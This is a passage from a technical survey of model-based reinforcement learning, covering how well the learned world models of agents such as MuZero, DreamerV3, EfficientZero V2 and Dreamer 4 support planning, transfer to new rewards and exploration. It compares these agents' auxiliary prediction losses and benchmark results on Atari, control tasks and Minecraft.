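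The researchers saved each agent's weights at several points in training and measured how well the saved models predicted reward. From a state $s_t$, they took a sequence of $h$ actions and compared the rewards $r$ that the environment gave with the rewards $u$ that the model predicted:

$$\text{error}=\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{k}u_t^{k}\right|$$

Suppose a sequence of ten actions in Cart Pole drops the pole after six steps, but the model predicts that the pole stays up. Each step with the pole up earns 1 point, so the model's predicted total is about 4 points too high. To evaluate a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged over the sequences that the policy would produce. This measure tests only the dynamics function and its reward predictions, without using MuZero's value network.

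Even for the policy that had collected the training data, the errors were close to zero only over short horizons. They grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to the number of steps unrolled in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). By this test, MuZero's training does not produce a value-equivalent model for the agent's own policy, let alone for every policy.

He and colleagues then tried every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. This gave 256 sequences per state in both Cart Pole, which has two actions, and Lunar Lander, which has four. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern held in all three environments and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data less varied.

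The 256 sequences include many that no sensible player would try. A fairer test is to check whether a model saved early in training can evaluate the better policy that the same agent follows later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the rewards of two policies to differ. When He and colleagues extended the horizon to 50 steps, the errors became much larger and the mismatch clearer.

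This is a problem for planning because a search can find a better policy only if the model gives that policy a higher value. In the light world, the model that keeps the light frozen fails in the same way once a policy depends on the light.

### Search without the policy network

He et al. removed the policy network's guidance from MuZero's tree search by giving every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model alone. As a control, they ran the same searches with the true rules of each environment.

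| Environment | Search guided by the policy network | Search without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Better than the policy network alone | Some success, but far below the same search with the true rules |
| Lunar Lander | Better than the policy network alone | Complete failure |
| Breakout | No better than the policy network alone | Complete failure |

Guided search works better partly because the policy network, besides saving time, keeps the search away from sequences that the model gets wrong. In Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues found smaller prediction errors along the paths of the guided search than along those of the unguided one.

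He et al. conclude that MuZero's model gives only limited help in finding better policies. They speculate that MuZero succeeds because unrolling a model lets the network represent values and policies better than a method such as deep Q-learning can. Consistent with this, Anand et al. found that a Q-learning agent improved on Procgen when it learned a five-step model, even though it never used the model for search.

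The unguided search is a much harder test than normal play. Random play inside the model ran for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 32 in Breakout and 128 in Lunar Lander, although training had unrolled the model for only five or ten steps. It also mostly followed action sequences that the agent would rarely choose. The failures show that the model can't replace the rules of the game over long stretches of random play. They are weaker evidence about MuZero's usual search, which looks a short way ahead and then relies on the value network. That search beat the policy network by a wide margin throughout training in all three environments, though the value network may account for much of the advantage.

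He and colleagues did not test agents with added losses, and they warn against applying their conclusions to such agents. They suspect that self-prediction or reconstruction would help a model generalise when data is scarce, because either loss provides a richer training signal. The MountainCar agent of de Vries and colleagues may support this, since its model stayed accurate for 200 steps. But that agent was following its own policy, so the result doesn't show that its model could evaluate other policies.

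### Strong Pong agents with weak models

An agent that learns to predict images might be expected to have a more reliable model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested five such agents. DreamerV3, TWISTER and STORM train their policies on latent states, Simulus on sequences of tokens, and DIAMOND on generated images. Each normally cycles through playing the real game, improving its model and improving its policy inside the model.

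Lu, Xia and colleagues trained each agent on about two hours of Pong and then froze its model. They used the agent's usual method to train a new policy from scratch inside the frozen model, with the same reward, and then tested that policy in the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
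| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four agents won nearly every point, but a new policy trained inside each one's model learned to lose. The test was repeated on all 26 Atari 100k games, without DIAMOND because of the computation required. The new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM.

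They also let a separate policy, trained in the real game, play inside each Pong model and watched the images the model generated. Balls disappeared or reversed direction in mid-air, a paddle vanished, and STORM's model failed to respond correctly to actions. When the agents' own policies played, the generated games looked consistent. The models were therefore most reliable on the kind of play they had trained on, as He and colleagues found for MuZero.

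The ball's small size may be part of the problem, because a reconstruction loss gives little weight to small objects. Lu, Xia and colleagues added a loss that measures only the average error on the ball's pixels. They trained each model with and without it on the same 100,000 recorded steps, then trained identical new policies on the images the models generated. The added loss raised the mean score by 5.8 points for DreamerV3, 8.6 for DIAMOND, 12.0 for TWISTER and 11.7 for Simulus, while STORM's score stayed at −21. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the loss's weight using the same kind of score that they reported. Even the best new policy, trained in DIAMOND's model, averaged −1.0.

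Lu, Xia and colleagues suggest that an agent can play well with a poor model because the model doesn't have to be reliable everywhere. While the agent is learning, the model only needs to produce useful variations on recent play, and new data from the real game keeps correcting it. If so, freezing the model partway through training should hurt the agent. When they tried this, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but the effect on TWISTER was weaker and Simulus did not get worse, so constant correction is only part of the explanation.

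The study used one training run per agent. Training in a frozen model also exposes errors unusually well, because a policy that can raise its reward by exploiting an error gets no feedback from the real game and will keep doing so. A low score therefore shows that an image loss alone does not produce a model that can replace the game, though the model may still be right about most of Pong.

### When lower prediction error does not help planning

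The size of a model's error can also be a poor guide to how well an agent can plan with it. Suppose a latent state consists of two numbers, the agent's position and the brightness of the background. Going to position 0 leads to (0, 5) and going to position 1 leads to (1, 5). One model predicts (0.5, 5) for both actions, with a squared error of 0.25. Another predicts (0, 3) and (1, 3), with a squared error of 4. Now suppose an agent wants to reach (1, 5) and picks the action with the closest predicted outcome. It has no preference between the actions with the first model, but chooses correctly with the second, even though the second model's error is 16 times as large.

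Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured this effect in trained models. They returned a simulator to the same state many times and tried $K$ different action sequences from it. For sequence $j$, let $p_j$ be the latent state that the model predicts at the end and $z_j$ the one that the encoder computes from what really happened. With bars for averages over the sequences, the error splits exactly into two parts:

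$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j\lVert p_j-z_j\rVert^2=\lVert\bar p-\bar z\rVert^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_j\lVert(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2$$

The first part is the error that all the action sequences share, such as a wrong background. The second is the error in how their outcomes differ, and a planner needs those differences to choose between sequences.

The tests covered four types of model, including DreamerV3, on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm and handling a cube. Each task had 256 starting states, with 300 action sequences from each. The planner preferred the sequences whose predicted outcomes were closest to a given goal in latent space. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the error shared by all actions was larger than the error in the differences between them. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences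 led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error.

Both corrections use the true outcomes, so neither is possible in practice. The result is also not universal, since correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks in a separate experiment with a model called LeWorldModel.

In a more extreme example, Min and colleagues removed LeWorldModel's safeguard against collapse. Its prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but its success rate fell on every task, so self-prediction error is a poor measure of a model's quality. In models that had not collapsed, the prediction step often lost information that the encoder had kept. On the reaching task, ranking LeWorldModel's action sequences by their predicted outcomes had a correlation of 0.46 with the true ranking, compared with 0.98 for ranking them by the encoded real outcomes. On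 the cube task, even the encoded real outcomes were useless for choosing actions.

Training models to predict the differences correctly proved easier than improving their plans. Min and colleagues retrained the prediction part of LeWorldModel 72 times with various losses, some of which reduced the errors that depend on the action. On the reaching task, one loss reduced these errors by 8.4% over the horizon used in training, but the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points (interval −8.1 to 3.5).

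None of these models was a MuZero-type agent. EfficientZero's consistency loss also measures error over the whole latent state, so a model could lower it mainly by predicting the background well. Its value and policy losses should counteract this, because they penalise a model that confuses a good outcome with a bad one.

### Changing the reward under a trained model

A planner that works towards a goal image can change goals freely, but MuZero needs a new reward predictor, value network and policy for each new reward. If the encoder and dynamics function are left unchanged, these new networks can use only the information kept in the latent state.

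The idea of separating knowledge of dynamics from knowledge of reward is older than MuZero. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent with a module for each, so that only the reward module needs retraining when the reward changes. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) argue that the latent states of current agents may depend on the training reward, entirely in MuZero and only partly in Dreamer.

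The proposed remedy extends DreamerV3 with a network that predicts named properties of the situation, such as the agent's coordinates, and a formula that computes the reward from those properties alone. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 on one particular square. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent is in the right column and 0.8 that it is in the right row, the predicted reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To change the task, the user changes the square in the formula, and the agent can plan for the new goal without further learning.

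The method of Tamassia and colleagues works only for rewards that depend on properties the designer listed in advance. They also warn that unless training includes the true values of those properties, the network may learn a mistaken version that happens to suit the original task. Because their method deliberately puts the necessary information into the model, it isn't evidence that ordinary training would do so.

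Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment with a MuZero-type agent in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*. They gave MuZero the self-prediction loss from SPR and first trained it without a task, rewarding it only for novelty. They measured novelty by how badly a network predicted the output of a second, random network on the same observation. This error shrinks as observations become familiar, so the agent keeps looking for new ones. They then switched to the task reward and continued training.

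In Crafter, the agent explored for 150 million steps and then practised the task for one million. The team also tried a Q-learning agent with the same architecture in either phase.

| Exploration phase | Task phase | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | MuZero | 16.4% | 12.7 |
| MuZero | Q-learning | 8.8% | 5.0 |
| Q-learning | MuZero | 6.2% | 9.3 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 6.7% | 6.9 |
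| None | MuZero | 4.4% | 8.5 |

Walker and colleagues reset parts of the agent before the task phase to see what had carried over. Resetting the dynamics function and its prediction heads lowered performance, so the model had learned something useful about Crafter. Resetting the policy head lowered it further, while resetting the reward and value heads made no visible difference. Some of the benefit therefore came from exploration habits rather than knowledge of the world.

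The benefit was smaller in other environments. In RoboDesk, where a robot arm faces the same desk in both phases and only the reward changes, the pretrained agent learned faster than one trained from scratch but ended at about the same level. On new Meta-World tasks with unfamiliar objects, its lead disappeared after about 20 million frames.

All parts of the agent kept learning under the new reward, so these experiments don't show how well the model could have supported that reward without further training. Walker and colleagues also did not test a version without the self-prediction loss. A cleaner test would freeze the encoder and dynamics function of a plain MuZero and of an EfficientZero, then train new reward, value and policy networks for each on a different reward. No such experiment appears to have been published. EfficientZero's decoder test shows that frozen latent states can hold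 enough detail to redraw the screen, but it doesn't test whether they can support a good policy for a different reward.

### Learning the model before the reward

Plan2Explore (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) comes close to this test. A Dreamer-type agent first explores without a task. Several networks predict what will happen next, and the agent earns a reward where their predictions disagree, because disagreement is a sign that it has seen too little. It then labels the stored experience with a new task's reward and learns a policy for that task inside its model.

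*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) extended this recipe to 24 exploration rewards and three ways of training the model. DreamerV3 reconstructs observations, NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's features of the next image, and R2-Dreamer matches the features of the current one. The researchers trained a separate reward predictor on task rewards but blocked its gradients so that no task could shape the latent states. They then trained task policies entirely inside the model.

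The resulting scores are called zero-shot because the agent never trained on the task in the real environment. The reward predictor still needed examples of the task reward, which came from the exploration data.

On 25 simulated robot tasks with joint readings as input, DreamerV3 matched an agent trained on the task itself under many of the exploration rewards. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter that the agent saw as images, DreamerV3 reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task, even with the best exploration reward. Craftax requires long chains of achievements, and an agent that has never made a pickaxe has no experience of what it can do with one.

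To test several rewards on one model, Keller and colleagues let a simulated two-legged walker explore, then trained separate policies to stand, walk and run with the same body and physics. The best models served these rewards about as well as training on the task would have. R2-Dreamer did particularly well when the input was joint readings, and DreamerV3 when it was images. R2-Dreamer's results show that a model can serve several related rewards without reconstructing anything, at least when its input is already compact. Three rewards for one body still cover far fewer goals than the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires.

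In a simulated kitchen, results depended heavily on what the agent happened to do while exploring. After DreamerV3 explored with one of the curiosity rewards, its policy for opening the microwave succeeded every time. None of the 24 exploration rewards led to a policy that could open the hinged cabinet, and only one led to a policy that ever succeeded with the bottom burner, with a 20% success rate.

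Exploring first can also speed up later practice. In Craftax, Keller and colleagues kept the best explorer's model and stored experience, added new task networks and let the agent practise for 500,000 steps. It scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch, which would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match it. The exploration itself had taken five million steps, so this approach saves experience overall only if the model is used for several tasks.

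More practice inside the model didn't always help. In Craftax, 50,000 updates on imagined experience gave better policies than 5,000, but 500,000 gave no further improvement and left the agent worse at learning from real play afterwards. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may be accurate in familiar situations but wrong about the ones that lead to further progress, so the policy commits to what the model gets right.

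### Separating the loss from the data

A model can be rich because its loss makes it keep a lot of information, or because the agent collected varied experience. The exploration rewards of Keller and colleagues isolate the effect of data well, because the researchers ensured that each reward could influence the model only through the experience the agent collected. They measured the benefit of exploring first as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on the task, and averaged it over nine combinations of environment, input and model loss. The average benefit was −1.7% for one exploration reward and 25.8% for another. The model losses were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data alone.

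Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, also varied the data. They trained an encoder without rewards on recorded Atari play, using SPR's self-prediction loss, predicting which action led from one state to the next, and learning to reach goal states. They then let the agent practise each game for two hours. The recordings came from random play, from a curious agent, from the early training of an ordinary agent, and from a mixture of its early and late play. Results were better when the recordings came from better or more exploratory players. The mixed recordings may have had an advantage partly because the agent that made them was learning to score in the same game.

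The effect of the loss is harder to isolate. In the Craftax tests, reconstruction generally did better than the other two losses, but Keller and colleagues caution that the three versions also differ in their added networks and in how heavily they weight each loss. The exploring policy learns inside the model and is rewarded for what is new to that model, so changing the loss also changes where the agent goes and what data it collects.

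The Pong experiment with the ball avoids this problem because Lu, Xia and colleagues trained every model on the same recorded steps. Changing only the loss made four of the five models better environments for learning Pong. The result is narrow because the researchers chose an object they already knew was important, and the reward never changed.

Added losses and broad experience cannot replace each other. A model trained on one reward may leave out things that the agent saw at every step. But no loss can teach an agent about situations it never met. Anand and colleagues suggested this lack of experience as one reason MuZero had trouble with new Meta-World tasks.

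## Survey of published agents: which losses the strongest ones use

Nearly all the leading agents since MuZero learn to predict latent states or observations. This is further evidence that these losses help, because researchers compete on shared benchmarks and tend to keep whatever raises the score. The evidence is less controlled than an ablation, but it reflects many more attempts than one team could make.

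### The leading agents

The table lists only the losses that an agent adds to those on reward, value and policy. Atari results are human-normalised scores, and control results are average points out of 1,000 on simulated robot tasks. Schrittwieser and colleagues published the first MuZero result, and Ye and colleagues produced the second with their own version of the agent. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the other Atari scores and the TD-MPC2 result. Liu and colleagues report the scores for MR.Q, whose official code they reran, and for OG-SPR, their own agent, which uses both kinds of loss.

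| Agent | Added losses | Use of the model | Data per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero (2019) | None | Tree search | 20 billion Atari frames | Median 2,041% |
| MuZero, small-data version (2021) | None | Tree search | 400,000 Atari frames | Median 23%, mean 56% |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Reconstruction, latent prediction | Practice inside the model | 400,000 Atari frames | Median 49%, mean 112% |
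| BBF (2023) | Self-prediction | Better features only | 400,000 Atari frames | Median 92%, mean 225% |
| TD-MPC2 (2023) | Self-prediction | Planning over action sequences | 50,000 or 100,000 control steps | 741 from joint readings |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Self-prediction | Tree search | 400,000 Atari frames | Median 129%, mean 243% |
| MR.Q (2025) | Self-prediction, prediction of episode endings | Better features only | 500,000 control steps | 599 from images |
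| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Reconstruction, latent prediction | Practice inside the model | 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft | Diamonds in 0.7% of episodes |
| OG-SPR (2026) | Self-prediction, next-observation prediction | Better features only | 500,000 control steps | 626 from images |

Which agent is strongest depends on the benchmark. MR.Q and OG-SPR lead on control from images, but on Atari 100k they average 90% and 81%, far behind BBF and EfficientZero V2.

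**EfficientZero V2** keeps EfficientZero's consistency loss. Its search considers a small sample of possible actions, so it can control robots as well as play Atari. It also changes the value targets for older experience. Each of the $N$ simulations in a search imagines a path of some length $H$ and estimates its return from the model's predicted rewards and the value at the end:

$$\hat V_n=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\hat r_t+\gamma^{H}\hat V(\hat s_H)$$

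The value target is the average over the simulations, so the agent trains its value network partly on its model's predictions, and errors in the model enter the targets. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of these targets that grows with the model's errors in predicting states, rewards and values. The bound is a reason to make latent states accurate in an agent that plans, but it doesn't measure what the consistency loss contributes. Their ablations don't measure this either, because they changed the search and the value target but kept the consistency loss.

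The headline scores for EfficientZero V2 do not match the game scores in the same table, which give a mean of 268% and a median of 123%. EfficientZero V2 leads BBF on both measures whichever figures are used, though BBF scored higher in 10 of the 26 games. If each game were a fair coin toss between the two agents, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three.

**BBF** is a model-free agent descended from SPR. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained it with Q-learning and SPR's self-prediction loss (*Bigger, Better, Faster*, 2023). Removing the self-prediction loss lowered its score substantially. They also tested the agent's components on 29 other Atari games, in case they had overfitted the design to the benchmark's 26, and found large benefits there too.

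**TD-MPC2** trains its encoder and dynamics model together to predict the next latent state, the reward and the value, with a stop-gradient on the latent target. To choose an action, it simulates many short action sequences and adds a value estimate at the end of each. Wang and colleagues count 9,216 predicted latent states per decision, compared with 32 for EfficientZero V2.

MR.Q is a model-free agent that learns to predict its future latent states, the reward and whether the episode ends. OG-SPR keeps its basic design and adds a decoder for the next observation and a prediction of the reward over the next few steps.

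**UniZero** (2024), another successor to MuZero, uses a transformer as its dynamics model. It learns to predict latent states together with reward, value and policy, and still plans with tree search.

### Exceptions and data budgets

MuZero is the clearest case of a strong agent trained only on task losses, though its small-data version did far worse. The two versions also differ in network size and settings, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap. MuZero does show that task losses can be enough for superhuman play when data is plentiful.

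Some agents without an added loss also do well on small budgets. Soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm, averaged 552 points on the 20 control tasks with joint readings, compared with 517 for DreamerV3. This fits the earlier finding that added losses matter less when the agent's input is a few meaningful numbers. TD-MPC2, which has an added loss, scored much higher than either, so an added loss can still go with better results on such inputs.

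DrQ-v2, a model-free agent that relies on image augmentation, is a similar exception on image-based tasks. It averaged 510 points over 28 tasks after 500,000 steps, compared with 485 for TD-MPC2 and 536 for DreamerV3, and its confidence interval overlaps with TD-MPC2's. On a different set of 20 tasks, with only 100,000 or 200,000 steps, DrQ-v2 averaged 410, DreamerV3 499 and EfficientZero V2 726. The gap between agents with and without predictive losses was wider in the test with less data, which fits the theory, although the tasks differed.

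Planning is not necessary for a high score either. On the 28 image tasks, MR.Q beat TD-MPC2, which plans, and DreamerV3, which trains inside its model. Like SPR, the agents BBF, MR.Q and OG-SPR don't use their predictions when choosing an action. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of whether those predictions would be good enough to plan with. Lu, Xia and colleagues found that even agents that train inside their models can play well when those models are weak.

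On Atari, the agents with added losses reached their scores with far less data than MuZero used for its records. The data budgets in the table are the ones researchers chose to test, not the smallest that would have worked. As a rough comparison, BBF about matched DQN, the original deep Q-learning agent, after two hours of play, while DQN had 500 times as much data. After a million steps, or about 18 hours, BBF matched Rainbow's performance after 20 million. But these agents differed in many ways besides the added loss.

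### What competition among designers can show

BBF's improvement is hard to attribute to a single component. BBF doubled the interquartile mean of its predecessor, SR-SPR, which already had the self-prediction loss. It used a 15-layer network with each layer four times as wide, reset parts of the network more strongly during training, added weight decay, and changed how far ahead the value targets look. Enlarging SR-SPR's network without the other changes made its performance collapse, so a self-prediction loss was not enough to make a large network work on little data.

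Compute requirements also influence which losses designers choose. BBF trains in about 10 hours on half a GPU, while EfficientZero needs 8.5 hours on four GPUs and about 512 processor cores. A loss that improves features without search at decision time is therefore attractive even if it doesn't give the agent a better model of the game.

The agents in the table also weren't developed independently. BBF inherited its loss from SPR, and EfficientZero V2 took its loss from EfficientZero, which uses nearly the same one. Liu and colleagues took their five-step horizon from earlier self-predictive agents. They started their search for a loss weight at SPR's value of 2 and settled on 5 after trying two tasks. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) builds on BBF and credits the loss with richer representations early in training. The five agents may therefore share a loss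 because many teams copied one good idea.

Schwarzer and colleagues remark that every agent in their main comparison uses some self-supervised loss, but one of those agents, DER (the tuned Rainbow), has none. They also acknowledge a 2022 paper by Li, Shang and colleagues, which argued that self-supervision does not improve reinforcement learning from images, though their own result seems to contradict it.

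Failed designs are mostly missing from the record because a team that adds a loss and sees no gain has little to publish. Popovici's thesis, in which reconstruction helped in none of three games, is an exception. The choice of benchmark also matters, because Atari 100k tests agents on little data, where an extra training signal should help most. Wang and colleagues report that EfficientZero V2's lead shrinks as agents get more data, but its rivals include agents with predictive losses, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Still, if the field had competed at billions of frames, it might have settled on different designs.

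Competition among designers also influences which losses agents use, while training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the chosen loss. For example, a decoder makes an agent in the light world represent the light even if the reward depends only on position. If this agent outscores its rivals, other designers will copy the decoder, and many models will represent the light although no reward ever favoured doing so.

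Most agents in the table use self-prediction instead, which would not force the model to include the light. Adding a loss therefore doesn't necessarily add knowledge that the reward doesn't require. The popularity of these losses is reasonable evidence that they help agents perform when data is limited. It is not evidence that reward alone would have produced the same models. If anything, it suggests that reward alone would not have done so on small data budgets, since designers chose to add the losses.

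### Dreamer 4: a model trained before the reward

Dreamer 4 separates learning about the world from learning about the task more sharply than earlier Dreamers. Hafner and colleagues trained it entirely on recordings of people playing Minecraft, in three phases:

1. *World model.* A tokenizer, which is an encoder and decoder with 400 million parameters, learns to compress video frames and rebuild them. Training hides up to 90% of each image from the encoder to improve what it learns. The researchers then freeze the tokenizer and train a dynamics model, with 1.6 billion parameters, to predict its representations of later frames from earlier frames and the player's actions.
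2. *Task.* The dynamics model receives a label for one of 20 tasks. It learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict the reward, and it goes on learning to predict video.
3. *Practice.* The policy improves by reinforcement learning on sequences that the model generates. Only the policy and value heads change, and the rest of the network stays frozen.

The tokenizer is frozen before the dynamics model starts learning, so the model cannot make its targets easier to predict. This prevents the kind of collapse that can occur in an agent like SPR.

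The first phase doesn't use the reward. In the second, the reward loss can change the dynamics model's weights, but Hafner and colleagues limited its influence. The part of the network that reads the task label has access to the predicted frames, but the part that predicts frames has no access to the label. They also trained video prediction only on clips drawn evenly from the recordings, not on clips selected because a player completed a task. Training on mostly successes might have made the model predict success too often. In the third phase, updating the whole network brought only small further benefits.

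Human players tried 16 tasks inside the resulting model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and succeeded at 14. The best earlier Minecraft model allowed five. However, the new model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change without cause.

In Dreamer 4, a policy trained by imitation did better when it started from the world model than when it started from Gemma 3, Google's general vision-language model, which had been trained on far more data. After practice inside the world model, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for the agent based on Gemma 3. It found diamonds in about seven of 1,000 episodes (0.7%). DreamerV3 found them in 0.4% of episodes, but the two results are not directly comparable because DreamerV3 had simpler controls and shorter episodes.

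The model could learn most of what it knew without action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. On one measure of image accuracy, these versions achieved 85% of the improvement that full labels gave over no labels, and on another they achieved all of it.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since revised to include Dreamer 4, compares Dreamer 4's training to that of large language models, which also learn to predict a large body of data before reinforcement learning begins. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, point out that most video world models, including Dreamer 4, train the encoder separately and usually for reconstruction alone. To improve this pretraining, they added losses that make the latent states easier to predict.

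A test on artificial data shows why it might help to combine reconstruction with a contrastive prediction loss, neither of which involves a reward. Each observation held two numbers that the agent's actions controlled and 100 numbers of pure noise. An encoder trained only to reconstruct produced latent states that were as hard to predict as the raw observation. One trained only on the contrastive loss kept little but the two useful numbers. An encoder trained on both losses reconstructed nearly as well as the reconstruction-only encoder, and its prediction error was almost 50 times lower. On videos of robot arms, the combined method, which also gave the decoder an earlier frame to work from, cut image errors by 15% to 24% in unfamiliar scenes and over long predictions.

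Dreamer 4 shows how rich a model can become when reward has almost no influence on its contents, but not what reward alone would produce. Human goals still influenced the model through its training data, which records what people chose to do in Minecraft. In an earlier experiment, Hafner and colleagues observed that a model trained only on the game's main world predicted poorly when started in the Nether, a separate dimension full of lava.
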